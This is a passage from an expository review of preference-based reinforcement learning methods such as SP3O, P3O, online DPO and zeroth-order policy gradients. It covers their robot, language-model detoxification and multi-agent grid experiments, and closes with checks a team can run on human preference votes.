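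Assmus and colleagues gave voters the same number of steps to watch for SP3O as for P3O and online DPO, but SP3O gets far more votes from them. In a 1,000-step task, P3O and online DPO each received votes on 45 pairs of full trajectories per update. The same number of steps allows votes on 9,000 pairs of five-step segments, 200 times as many. The number of segment pairs grows with task length, while the number of trajectory pairs stays at 45. The extra votes alone could explain much of SP3O's growing lead.

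The experiment also tested SP3O with simulated voters who knew more about the future than a person would. To each segment's return, the program added the discounted rewards that the agent actually collected after the segment ended. A person who sees only five steps has to guess those rewards.

ZPG's poor result on HalfCheetah is consistent with its strong result in the previous table, where it started from a policy that imitated an expert and made 1,000 updates. Here it started from a random policy and made only 100 updates, and 100 random directions cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions.

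Assmus and colleagues also tested segment lengths from 5 to 40 steps on HalfCheetah, with six viewing budgets and 4,000 seeds. The best length rose with the budget, as their error formula predicts. In another comparison, clipping worked better than a KL penalty on Ant and HalfCheetah, but there was no clear difference on Swimmer.

### A language model and a toxicity classifier

Assmus and colleagues also trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model from 2021, to write less toxic text. At each of 2,000 steps, the model wrote two continuations for each of eight prompts. P3O and online DPO compared whole continuations, while SP3O compared single sentences. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the text with the lower score won if the difference was at least 0.05.

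For the same KL divergence from the original model, SP3O reduced toxicity more than online DPO and about as much as P3O. When continuations could run to 256 tokens instead of 64, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while online DPO and P3O slowed down. The trade-off between toxicity and divergence stayed much the same, so the advantage was speed. Longer continuations again gave SP3O more pairs to learn from.

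This experiment provides little evidence about human votes. Detoxify generated the votes and also scored the final result, so the test cannot detect text that the classifier misjudges. The votes had no noise, and the score for a sentence did not depend on what came next, although SP3O's theory assumes that voters consider the future. Zhang and Ying leave tests with real preference feedback on robots and language models to future work.

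### Networks of agents

Dai and colleagues tested their distributed version of ZPG on four agents that had to reach the same cell of a 5×5 grid. Each agent has 125 parameters. It receives a penalty for every step and for its distance from the goal, and a reward of 10 when it arrives. Random disturbances affect at most 10 percent of moves.

In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm came close to the best possible value over five seeds. It beat DPO and an actor-critic method that used the true rewards. The simulated votes come from those same rewards and can't add information about them, so the actor-critic method probably did worse because of its settings or the amount of data it received. Adding a penalty for collisions did not change the ranking.

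Increasing the votes per pair from 200 to 1,000 helped a little, while increasing the pairs from 100 to 500 helped more. This agrees with the earlier calculation that having too few pairs is usually the larger source of error. The number of steps shown to voters hardly mattered, because the agents can reach the goal in four steps and even the shortest records had five.

The larger test had 20 agents catching 10 prey on an 8×8 grid. Each agent had 100 pairs, and each pair received 200 votes. The algorithm again beat both baselines. Using more pairs and showing voters the behaviour of more distant agents both improved the results.

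### What the tests leave out

| Test | Source of votes | Reward model | Chance in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG, grid | Simulated | Fitted once | High |
| Sign-SZPO, robots | Simulated | Fitted once | Very low |
| Sign-SZPO, grid | Simulated | Fitted once | High |
| SP3O, robots | Simulated | None | Very low |
| SP3O, language model | Classifier | None | None |
| Distributed ZPG | Simulated | None | Low |

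None of these papers compares an estimated value difference with the true one. They report the return of the trained policy, which also depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the starting point. The comparison is easy in a simulator, because experimenters can run both policies many more times after collecting the votes, then average their true returns. This would show directly how much of the error comes from bias, too few votes or too few pairs.

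The tests also do not cover the case where a majority vote is most likely to fail, when one policy wins rarely but by a large amount. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that single-trajectory comparisons may have worked on their robots because the rewards were regular. They add that the policies may still have been too far from the best one for the problem to appear.

### Checks to run before and during training

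A team that plans to use human votes can first show people pairs of records whose difference in value is known. The simplest case is a pair of equally good records, where the one on the left should win half the time. If the left one instead wins 52.5 percent of the time, the team needs about 3,100 votes for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias.

Pairs with larger known gaps can be used to test the link function. Suppose a warehouse robot's return is the number of boxes it delivers, and gaps of 1, 2 and 4 boxes give vote shares of 62, 73 and 88 percent. The log-odds are 0.49, 0.99 and 1.99. They roughly double each time the gap doubles, so a logistic link fits. If the last share were 80 percent, the log-odds would be only 1.39, and the inverse logistic would underestimate large gaps. About 400 votes per gap are enough to detect a discrepancy of this size.

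Repeated votes show whether the answers are really independent. Suppose a crowd splits evenly on a pair, but two answers from the same person agree 90 percent of the time. The correlation between those answers is 0.8. If five people vote 20 times each, their 100 votes are worth only

100/(1 + 19 × 0.8) ≈ 6

independent votes. Asking more people would help much more than asking the same people again.

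The most direct check compares the votes with a measured return. It can be run in a simulator or on a task with a trustworthy measurement, such as delivery time. The experimenter perturbs the policy in a random direction by the same μ as in training, collects the usual votes, and measures the value difference on separate runs. It takes about 200 directions to distinguish a method that picks the right sign 60 percent of the time from a coin toss.

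Mistakes on small differences matter less, so it is better to average the measured differences after reversing the sign of those where the votes favoured the original policy. For example, suppose the true differences are 0.30, −0.10 and 0.02, and the votes get only the last sign wrong. The average is (0.30 + 0.10 − 0.02)/3 = 0.127, compared with 0.140 for perfect votes. The differences are measured on separate runs from those that people judged, so the noise in them cancels over many directions. A clearly positive average means small steps in the voted directions should improve the policy. The check needs repeating during training because the differences shrink near a stationary policy and the votes may start to favour the wrong side.
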